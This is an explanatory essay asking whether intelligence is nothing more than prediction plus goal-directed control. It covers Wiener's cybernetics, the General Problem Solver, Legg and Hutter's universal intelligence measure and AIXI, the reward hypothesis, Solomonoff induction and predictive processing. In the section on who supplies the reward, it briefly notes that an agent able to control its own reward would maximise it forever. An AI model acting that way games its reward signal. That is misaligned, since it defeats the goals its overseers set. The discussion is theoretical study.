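# Whether Intelligence Can Be Identified with Prediction and Instrumental Control

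## What does it mean to say that intelligence is prediction and control?

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. In artificial intelligence (AI), and in parts of neuroscience and philosophy, many define it as the ability to predict, to achieve goals, or both. The strongest version, the identity claim, is that intelligence is nothing more than prediction together with instrumental control. Instrumental control means bringing about the outcomes a goal calls for, whatever the goal is. The claim has current defenders. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions and settles on a similar one, the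 ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

A chess program finds moves that lead to checkmate and beats every human player, but it can pursue no other goal. A weather model forecasts rain better than any unaided person but does nothing to control it. A wise friend forecasts less well than the model and plans less deeply than the program. If someone asks the friend how to win a promotion, the friend may use prediction and control, knowing how the boss will react and which steps would work. But the friend may also question the goal itself and answer that the promotion is not worth having.

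Most people would call the friend intelligent and would argue about the other two. If intelligence is prediction and control, all three differ only in how well and how widely they predict and control. A critic will object that the friend's last answer takes another kind of thinking, because the friend is judging the goal itself. A defender can reply that the friend is still predicting and controlling, by forecasting misery and serving the broader goal of a good life. Much of the dispute depends on whether that reply works.

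### The basic terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. The chess program is an agent whose environment is the board and the opponent. The weather model chooses no actions, so it is not an agent in this sense.

A goal is an outcome that an agent's actions aim at. Engineers often turn it into a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is meeting a goal set from outside the agent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948, second edition 1961), describes an early checkers program that learned this way. It counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and used the results to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of learning and practice, it could beat its programmer.

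Prediction loss measures how far a system's forecasts were from what happened. A common version is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Forecasts of 20 and 22 degrees for days that reach 21 and 25 miss by 1 and 3, so the loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. When the forecast is a probability, researchers usually take the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual outcome. If it rains, the loss is about 0.15 bits for a system that gave rain a 90 per cent chance and about 3.3 bits for one that gave it 10 per cent.

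Some definitions of intelligence also use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer output x. No general procedure can compute it exactly. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. A predictor can only exploit patterns that exist, and the lower K is relative to the length of the data, the more pattern there is to exploit.

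The last two terms come from philosophy. Instrumental reason finds efficient means to given ends. Substantive reason, which the philosopher Max Horkheimer called objective reason, judges whether the ends are worth pursuing. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, illustrates instrumental reason with animals at a window. A fly keeps bumping into the glass and a cobra tries to get around it. A cat may remember the glass from last time, a chimpanzee may see that a stone would break it, and a human may find the key to the door. The comparison covers how flexibly the animals try to get past the glass, not whether doing so is a good idea. Müller describes AI's usual notion of intelligence as "instrumental and normative", meaning that it sets a standard for choosing means.

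### Four claims in one sentence

"Intelligence is prediction and control" can mean four different things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

It can mean that prediction and control are necessary for intelligence, so that nothing lacking either one is intelligent. A counterexample would be something intelligent that lacks one of the two. The weather model, which predicts but does not control, would qualify if it is intelligent. A person lost in contemplation, who is not controlling anything around them, may be a better case. Defenders can fairly answer that such a person is still controlling their own attention, but the more broadly they define "control", the less the claim rules out.

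The claim that intelligence is prediction and control can mean that anything that predicts and controls is intelligent. A counterexample would be a system that does both but is not intelligent. A heating controller that uses tomorrow's forecast to warm the house before a cold front does both, and few people would call it intelligent. The natural reply is that the controller does one thing in one setting, which is why the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter require success across a wide range of environments. A system that succeeded everywhere by an unintelligent inner process would be a harder counterexample to answer. Müller raises the same difficulty about the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Whether passing is enough depends on whether intelligence is just intelligent behaviour or also requires the right internal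 structure.

To say that intelligence is prediction and control is to claim more than that they always occur together. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys, and vice versa, having a heart would not be the same thing as having kidneys. Similarly, even if every intelligent being predicted and controlled, and vice versa, both abilities might be effects of something else, such as understanding. A good theory of that kind would be evidence against the identity claim, even without a counterexample.

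Finally, an engineer may mean only that prediction and control make a useful working definition. Odd cases barely weaken this claim, but it fails if research that follows the definition goes wrong, for instance if systems keep scoring better but still lack what the researchers wanted. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) starts from the point that a definition influences the path of research, and proposes defining intelligence instead as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, since that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

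Authors easily shift between the last two claims. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang set out to define a research area but produced only a theory of what intelligence is. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, argues in the online edition of his book at Antikythera that prediction may explain intelligence and even life, but says that he did not design his definitions to settle single cases such as chatbots. This protects his view from quick counterexamples, but the view then rests entirely on his explanations.

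### How to judge a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar quarrel in 1950, over the word "probability". His method, explication, replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). He asked four things of the replacement:

- **Similarity.** In most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowed.
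- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps researchers to state general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example was "fish". The word once covered more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis", that excludes sea mammals. The new concept fits the old usage less well, but zoologists accepted this because it let them make more true generalizations about the remaining animals. A new definition can still stray too far from the old meaning. Chen points out that nobody would accept defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, even though that definition is exact and simple.

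Temple University's *Working Definition* warns against pressing any one requirement for a definition too hard, since a more exact and simple definition is often less similar to the original word. Defining intelligence as prediction and control is simple, and it is exact because reward and prediction loss turn the vague comparison "cleverer than" into a number, much as the thermometer did for "warmer than". But the definition is less similar to the ordinary word, since people also call a wise friend "intelligent" for having good sense about what to want. Carnap found that "probability" had been used for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept would cover both. "Intelligence" may also refer to two concepts, in which case prediction and control could be an excellent account of skill at achieving goals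 without explaining wisdom in choosing them.

Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words, so replacing the question with a clearer one is progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that Carnap's explication never yields the one "correct" replacement, only a better or worse one for some purpose. Satisfying all four criteria well would therefore support the engineer's claim but would not establish the identity claim. Temperature is still an encouraging precedent for defenders of the identity claim, because physicists connected it so fruitfully with the motion of molecules that many people now say temperature in a gas simply is that motion.

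### Purpose as feedback

The pairing of prediction with control goes back to the Second World War, when Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner had to fire at where the plane would be. A pilot under fire will swerve, but too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious, and under strain he tends to fly as he was trained to. His path therefore has statistical regularities. Wiener used them to work out which operation on the past path predicts the future path with the smallest mean squared error.

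Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to a short essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific notion by describing it from the outside. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion isn't directed at any final condition. Negative feedback guides purposeful behaviour, meaning that the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next.

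Wiener's household example of feedback is the thermostat. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it compares that setting with a sensor's reading of the room. If the reading is 17, the thermostat increases the flow of fuel. The room warms, and the sensor's new reading goes back into the comparison. Once the room passes 20, the thermostat cuts the fuel, the room cools, and the cycle starts again. The feedback is "negative" because each correction opposes the departure from the setting.

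This can go wrong. If the radiators stay hot long after the fuel stops, the room overshoots, then cools too far, and a badly designed thermostat can send the house into violent swings. Wiener gives the mathematics for the simplest (linear) systems. A command X enters, a motor multiplies whatever it receives by A, and the system subtracts a fraction λ of the output from the command. The output is then

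X · A / (1 + λA).

When λA is large, this is close to X/λ, so the result hardly depends on the motor or its load, which is why feedback is attractive. But a delayed correction can arrive after the error has reversed and so increase it. If λA reaches −1, the denominator is zero and the system can oscillate without any further command.

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients behave like this when they reach for something. He said that people with injuries to the cerebellum may swing a hand past a pencil and then back past it, a condition called purpose tremor. This is good evidence that feedback guides at least some voluntary movement, which is all Wiener concluded from it, but it is much weaker evidence about thinking.

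The 1943 essay treats prediction as a refinement of control. An amoeba follows a source as it moves, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction and that humans may be capable of quite high ones, an early form of the idea that intelligence grows with predictive power. Their scheme also implies that control can exist without prediction, as in the amoeba and the thermostat. It does not cover choosing the goal well, which is left to whoever sets the dial.

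### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon took the idea of reducing a gap between temperatures and applied it to solving problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes their 1957 program, the General Problem Solver, which uses a method called means-ends analysis. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needs a starting state, a goal state, and operators that change one state into another. It also needs a way to detect differences between states and a table that links each kind of difference to operators that might reduce it.

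Suppose the General Problem Solver is given the goal of getting a letter from a desk to a friend in another town. It compares the current state with the goal state and finds a difference in location, which its table links to posting. Posting requires a stamp, and the letter has none, so the program sets a subgoal of getting the letter stamped and searches for an operator that does this. After applying that operator, it returns to posting. The program handles many kinds of error with many remedies and works out the order in which to apply them, while a thermostat has only one of each.

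The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved problems in several fields but fell short of its makers' hopes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Problems with GPS* gives several reasons. The program stored a complete description of the world at every step, which confined it to small problems. Reaching a subgoal could undo a higher goal and trap the program in a loop. The difference between the present state and the goal may also be a poor guide to action. For example, a chess player who knows the goal is checkmate does not thereby know how to open the game. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, judges that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed.

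The program worked best when someone had already defined the goal clearly and fixed the rules. Evgeny Morozov, in the Boston Review (2024), makes a broader criticism, treating early AI as instrumental reason in mechanical form. Such a criticism relies on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Simon (1973) had already argued that no real boundary separates the two, and that there was no reason to think AI would need unknown kinds of process to handle ill-structured ones. Ohlsson's verdict does not settle this disagreement, because the program's failures were failures to reach goals. They count against means-ends analysis as a general method, but someone who identifies intelligence with prediction and control can accept all of them.

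## Is intelligence the ability to achieve goals?

The General Problem Solver reached goals in a few fields where someone had already fixed the rules. A more ambitious idea is that intelligence is the ability to reach goals of any kind in almost any environment. Its best-known version comes from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition, on which intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

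Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out words that many of the others contain, such as "understand" and "learn". They answer that these abilities are implicit, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. This is convincing for learning but less so for what some other definitions include. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, called the fundamental faculty judgement or "good sense", although he also described it as adapting to circumstances. The AI researcher H. Nakashima held that an intelligent system starts without criteria for handling information properly and acquires them as it works. On that view an agent partly works out what counts as success, whereas in Legg and Hutter's definition this is given. The collection is good evidence that achieving goals is a common theme in definitions of intelligence, but weaker evidence that intelligence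 consists of nothing else.

### From a sentence to a formula

"Wide" is vague, and Chen counts terms like "broad" against a definition because people can interpret them as they please. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, replaced the vague phrase with mathematics. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent takes an action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Only the reward conveys the goal to the agent. Rewards can teach a machine that may not understand instructions, just as treats can teach a dog a trick.

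One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a better agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess. The goal is part of the environment here, so a game with a different goal would be a different environment.

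The universal intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **Υ(π)**, upsilon of π, is the policy's score.
- **μ** is a single environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can work out the probabilities.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
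- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means that the products for all the environments are added together.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments with a bounded total reward, so that they don't have to pick a discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1 a round for good. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Under the bound, this is determined by how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

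The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. The four numbers don't rule out 58, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter want this kind of reasoning to help agents do well on average.

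The resulting ranking is sensible for simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. An agent that also remembers its last two moves generally does better again. One that looks two steps ahead does better still, because it will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to get the reward of sliding down.

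### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses each one's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), as its starting probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. It then averages each possible plan's reward across all the hypotheses and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average.

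AIXI consists only of a predictor and a maximiser. If Υ is the right measure of intelligence, then prediction and instrumental control are enough for the highest possible intelligence, and AIXI is the clearest model of the identity claim. AIXI is still used as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places it at the end of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence.

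### The choice of reference machine

Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64, or about 0.241. B's is 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.220. A is rated more intelligent, even though B does far better in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment contributes most of each total.

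But simplicity depends on the reference machine, the general-purpose computer used to measure program length. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. Suppose another machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments. A's score then drops to about 0.077 and B's rises to about 0.291. By this measure, B is now nearly four times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

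Changing the machine can alter K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A few bits hardly matter for the complexity of a long string of data, but in Υ they are in an exponent. The swap changes K by only 4 bits for each of two environments, which multiplies one environment's weight by 16 and divides the other's by 16.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as that policy promises even a small reward. To make AIXI do nothing, the machine gives a very high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI never finds out that acting would not end its rewards, because this world and the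 normal one look identical until it acts.

It follows that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's version of Υ, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's version. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike call their results "entirely negative" and conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

This problem applies mainly to the half of the identity claim that concerns control. For a pure predictor that uses the same kind of weights on a computable sequence of bits, a change of machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so a bad starting assumption can stop the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

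Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that a new machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The obvious reply, to use a natural machine and dismiss the rigged ones, requires a test of naturalness, and nobody has a good one. According to Leike and Hutter, one attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the mathematics had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate into a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. A machine rigged in favour of doing nothing might also pass, since "do nothing" is a very short program.

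Forcing the agent to explore also helps, and a modified agent called BayesExp eventually approaches the best possible performance on average, whatever the machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action leads to poor performance, because poor performance is then the best possible.

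*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) draws from this work the more radical conclusion that complexity is a feature of how someone interprets the world and may have no connection with objective performance. That goes beyond what Leike and Hutter proved. They showed that some machines give absurd results, which does not make all machines equally reasonable. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal", and suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. This would make the measure more useful but less universal, and a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

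### Who supplies the reward?

Legg and Hutter's agent, like Wiener's thermostat, has its goal set from outside. They recognise that this is a simplification, because the physical universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and in people the reward signal arises inside the body, as when a hot stove causes pain. But if an agent had complete control over its own reward, its perfect policy would be to give itself the maximum for ever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but for convenience they treat that system as part of the environment.

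If goals can be rational, which is disputed, Υ does not measure an agent's skill at choosing them. Defenders can point out that Υ favours no particular goal, since it averages over every computable reward. The objection is that serving all goals equally well does not involve choosing any of them.

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to define a reward that does not have to be supplied from outside. He derives it from the environment itself and a resource such as program length, running time or energy. He lists five properties that such a reward should have, including that it comes from the environment, applies universally and favours achievement. He also distinguishes an agent's competence, measured against the best possible performance, from how quickly that competence improves with experience.

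The proposal still requires someone to choose a resource, much as someone had to choose the reference machine, and different resources give different rewards. If the resource is the number of actions, a computer can calculate the measure in a reasonable time, but if it is program length, no computer can calculate it without outside help. McCane presents the result as a family of canonical rewards, which is more principled than letting a designer invent any reward. The proposal also leaves open which achievements are worth having.

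### A score that no one can compute

Because K is uncomputable, no program can calculate Υ or run AIXI exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity that would allow a shorter description. No one can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests. If they defined randomness as passing the battery, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

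A practical test could generate random programs, treat each one as an environment, and weight the agent's results by the program's length. It could also replace K with a measure that counts running time as well as length. Legg and Joel Veness developed a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Approximating the measure counters the objection that the definition is useless, but any approximation has to use a particular reference machine.

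A related complaint is that AIXI ignores the computation that thinking requires. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description may still take an enormous amount of computation to predict, and that the AIXI ideal leaves out what an agent saves by doing such work once and reusing the results. Much of what people admire as cleverness saves computation in this way, such as spotting a symmetry that makes a long calculation unnecessary. Legg and Hutter deliberately exclude computational efficiency from their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Their measure, Υ, does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data, but they treat computational efficiency as a separate virtue.

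The exclusion has the strange result that an agent can score well just by looking up its moves in a table. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable policy can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's opening moves this way, provided that later rewards count for little enough. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of case, since they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Anyone who thinks that intelligence requires the right inner process will see the table as a counterexample.

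### Intelligence, money and strength

Inheriting a billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve most of their goals, but it wouldn't make them more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't count wealth as intelligence, although their one-sentence definition, taken alone, seems to. The formula scores a policy by placing that same policy in every environment, and money is part of some environments, like a good starting position in a board game. Physical strength is part of the environment for the same reason.

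Charisma is harder to classify. Part of it is skill in reading and persuading people, which a policy can contain and which is plausibly a form of intelligence, but part of it is physical, such as a pleasant voice. The formula requires a sharp line between the agent's decisions and everything else, but living things have no such line, since the same body produces an animal's strength and its thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy drew this line by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This fixes the definition, but it also implies that achieving goals is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

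### Any behaviour can look like the pursuit of a goal

For any policy, we can define a reward that an agent receives only while it does exactly what the policy prescribes, and the policy will maximise that reward. A stone, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of lying still. Rosenblueth and colleagues' test for purpose has the same weakness, because an ingenious enough observer can interpret anything as directed at a final condition. Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that, across all computable environments, no policy can do better than another in one environment without doing worse in a different one.

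*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the observer doesn't know how the agent plans, so observing an agent more closely does not solve the problem. The same losing moves could come from a chess player who wants to win but plans badly, or from one who wants to lose and plans well.

So "intelligence is the ability to achieve goals" rules out nothing until someone restricts what counts as a goal. Υ includes one such restriction. Its formula fixes the weights of all the rewards in advance, so the agent can't choose the reward that suits it best. A stone gets a perfect score in an environment that rewards lying still, but does badly in most others. A reward for copying an elaborate policy step by step also gets little weight on an ordinary reference machine, because its description has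 to include the policy. This is a good answer, although it depends on the choice of machine.

Another restriction is to count something as a goal only if it is much easier to recognise than to reach. A short program can check whether a position is checkmate, but finding the moves that lead there takes a lot of work. The stone's "goal" of lying still doesn't qualify, because lying still takes no more work than checking that the stone does so. This restriction captures much of what people mean by pursuing a goal, but it makes the definition depend on how much computation is needed, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

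### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that each mental ability, and intelligence as a whole, can be understood as a means of getting as much reward as possible. For example, a squirrel whose reward is food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter, so it develops perception, memory and planning because they help it get food. If they are right, a good enough learner that maximises reward in a rich enough environment will acquire all mental abilities without engineers having to build each one separately.

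In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues dispute the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward. A person deciding whether to take a job weighs pay, friends and health, and may refuse to trade one for another at any fixed rate. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases, a view Vamplew and colleagues reject.

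*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) settles part of this dispute by proving that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends on the present situation and not on the past. For example, a robot might have to turn the same way at two forks, either left both times or right both times. A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to each possible turn at each fork. Left-left and right-right both succeed, so both must earn the maximum total. Left-right and right-left contain the same four turns between them, so together they earn just as much, which means each of them must also earn the maximum. The reward therefore cannot distinguish success from failure. A reward that can also depend on what the robot did at the first fork can distinguish them, so the result does not rule out other kinds of reward.

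*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies exactly which conditions a goal must meet for maximising a summed reward to capture it. One condition is that the preferences behind the goal are not circular. The paper neither confirms nor refutes Richard Sutton's older conjecture that reward can express all goals and purposes. It also distinguishes that conjecture from the thesis of "Reward is enough", a paper Sutton co-wrote. A reward might express a goal perfectly and still fail to produce intelligence in an agent that pursues it.

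*Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the whole framework, arguing that maximising reward does not explain what people and animals do. It cites the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised the assumption that rational people always pursue their own interest. A defender can reply that helping others may itself be rewarding, but explaining every apparent counterexample this way would make the hypothesis as unfalsifiable and uninformative as the claim about the stone. Silver and colleagues have a stronger case when they name the reward beforehand, as with the squirrel's food or a win at the board game Go, because the hypothesis could then turn out to be false.

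The same critique described reward-based training as successful only in a narrow class of applications. That judgement no longer holds, since developers now use such training to improve general-purpose language models at mathematics, programming and long tasks. But these models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, so their success does not show that reward alone would have been enough.

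## Is intelligence the ability to predict?

The success of language models, which are first trained to predict text, has revived the old idea that intelligence is the ability to predict and that goals only determine what someone does with that ability. This would explain why an astronomer can be brilliant about stars that no one can control. "Prediction" here covers any estimate of something the predictor has not yet observed, including a geologist's guess about an ancient sea.

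### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that could learn any pattern a computer can produce. It is the predictor inside AIXI.

Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a random program, with one coin toss for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) explains that Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a string x as the chance that x appears when the computer runs on random input:

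M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol by comparing M for the data followed by 0 with M for the data followed by 1. Suppose the data so far are 0101010 and only two programs fit them. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever, and the other is 28 bits long and prints 0101010 followed by endless zeros. The shorter program has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 1 a 99.6 per cent chance of being next. Infinitely many programs actually fit any data, but short ones still have most of the weight.

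If a program of ℓ bits generates the whole sequence, the predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most ℓ times, however long the sequence runs. Each time this happens, M falls by at least half, but M can never fall below 2^(−ℓ) because the program always fits the data. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, the predictor therefore makes at most 20 such mistakes.

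Like AIXI, the predictor is uncomputable, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually produce the right output or run for ever without doing so. Predictors that computers can run face another limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that the simplest such predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of roughly n. A machine that predicts very widely must therefore be complex, even if the definition of intelligence as prediction is simple.

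### Why good prediction is good compression

In Claude Shannon's information theory, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record in the best possible code. Suppose a predictor gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 to four symbols that then occur in a row. Recording them takes 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. A worse predictor that gave each symbol a probability of 1/8 would need 12 bits, and a better one that gave each 1/2 would need 4.

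The saving is possible because the sender and the receiver can run the same predictor. Both have the probabilities before each symbol arrives, so they can give the shortest codes to the most likely symbols. The receiver decodes each symbol and feeds it to the predictor to get the codes for the next one. Engineers can turn any predictor into a compressor this way, and they can also treat a compressor as a predictor, since a 3-bit code corresponds to a probability of 1/8.

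Next-word training minimises the same quantity. A language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow. Its prediction loss is the number of bits needed to encode the token that did follow, using those probabilities. The training program then slightly changes the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. If the four symbols above were tokens, the total loss would be 7 bits, or 1.75 per token. At 1.5 bits per token, the same text would fit into 6 bits.

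This calculation leaves out the length of the predictor, even though the receiver needs the predictor to decode the text. A predictor that had memorised the text could give every token a probability of 1, so the encoded text would take zero bits, but the predictor itself would be about as long as the text. A fair count adds the length of the predictor to the length of the encoded text. Finding a short rule behind the data then reduces the total a lot, whereas memorising the text doesn't reduce it.

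Agüera y Arcas uses this point to defend language models in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Crockett (2025). A child can memorise the one-digit multiplication table, but there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and a method of multiplying takes far less space to store than all their products. He concludes that compression "forces understanding". The argument is strongest when storage is limited. A large model has room to memorise many passages and keep rough rules of thumb, so a low loss does not by itself show that it has found the method. Whether such models understand anything is a separate dispute.

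### The predictive brain

A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the brain has to work out which is more likely. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz studied this kind of inference in the 1860s. Agüera y Arcas, in the online edition at Antikythera, credits him with being the first to make prediction the basic principle of intelligence.

The modern version is predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and reducing the errors. It describes the brain as a stack of layers, with the lowest dealing with details such as edges and the higher ones with objects and longer stretches of time. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back only the difference between the prediction and what happened. If someone expects a cat behind a fence, the higher layers predict strips of fur between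 the slats, and few errors come back up as long as fur appears. If a dog's muzzle appears, errors travel upwards until some layer replaces "cat" with "dog" and new predictions flow down. Sending only the errors saves effort because, as in file compression, whatever can be predicted doesn't need to be sent.

The brain is supposed to weight each prediction error by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance and measures how reliable a signal is. Suppose a driver expects the car in front to be 20 metres away, with a variance of 4, but it looks 26 metres away. In clear weather the variance of what she sees is 2, which makes it twice as precise as her expectation, so it gets two thirds of the weight and her estimate moves to 24 metres. In fog that variance rises to 12, so what she sees gets only a quarter of the weight and her estimate moves to 21.5 metres. She would see what she expects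 if she trusted her predictions too much, and react to noise if she relied too heavily on her senses.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a layered network of this kind and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Its error units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Long edges are common in nature, so the higher layer predicts them well and leaves little error. This result is a success for the theory, although other kinds of circuit can produce the same response. The theory could also explain why the brain has more connections down from higher layers than up from lower ones. But even the computer scientist Gamez, who supports predictive theories of the brain and built a measure of intelligence on the idea, judged in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) that there was little evidence for them.

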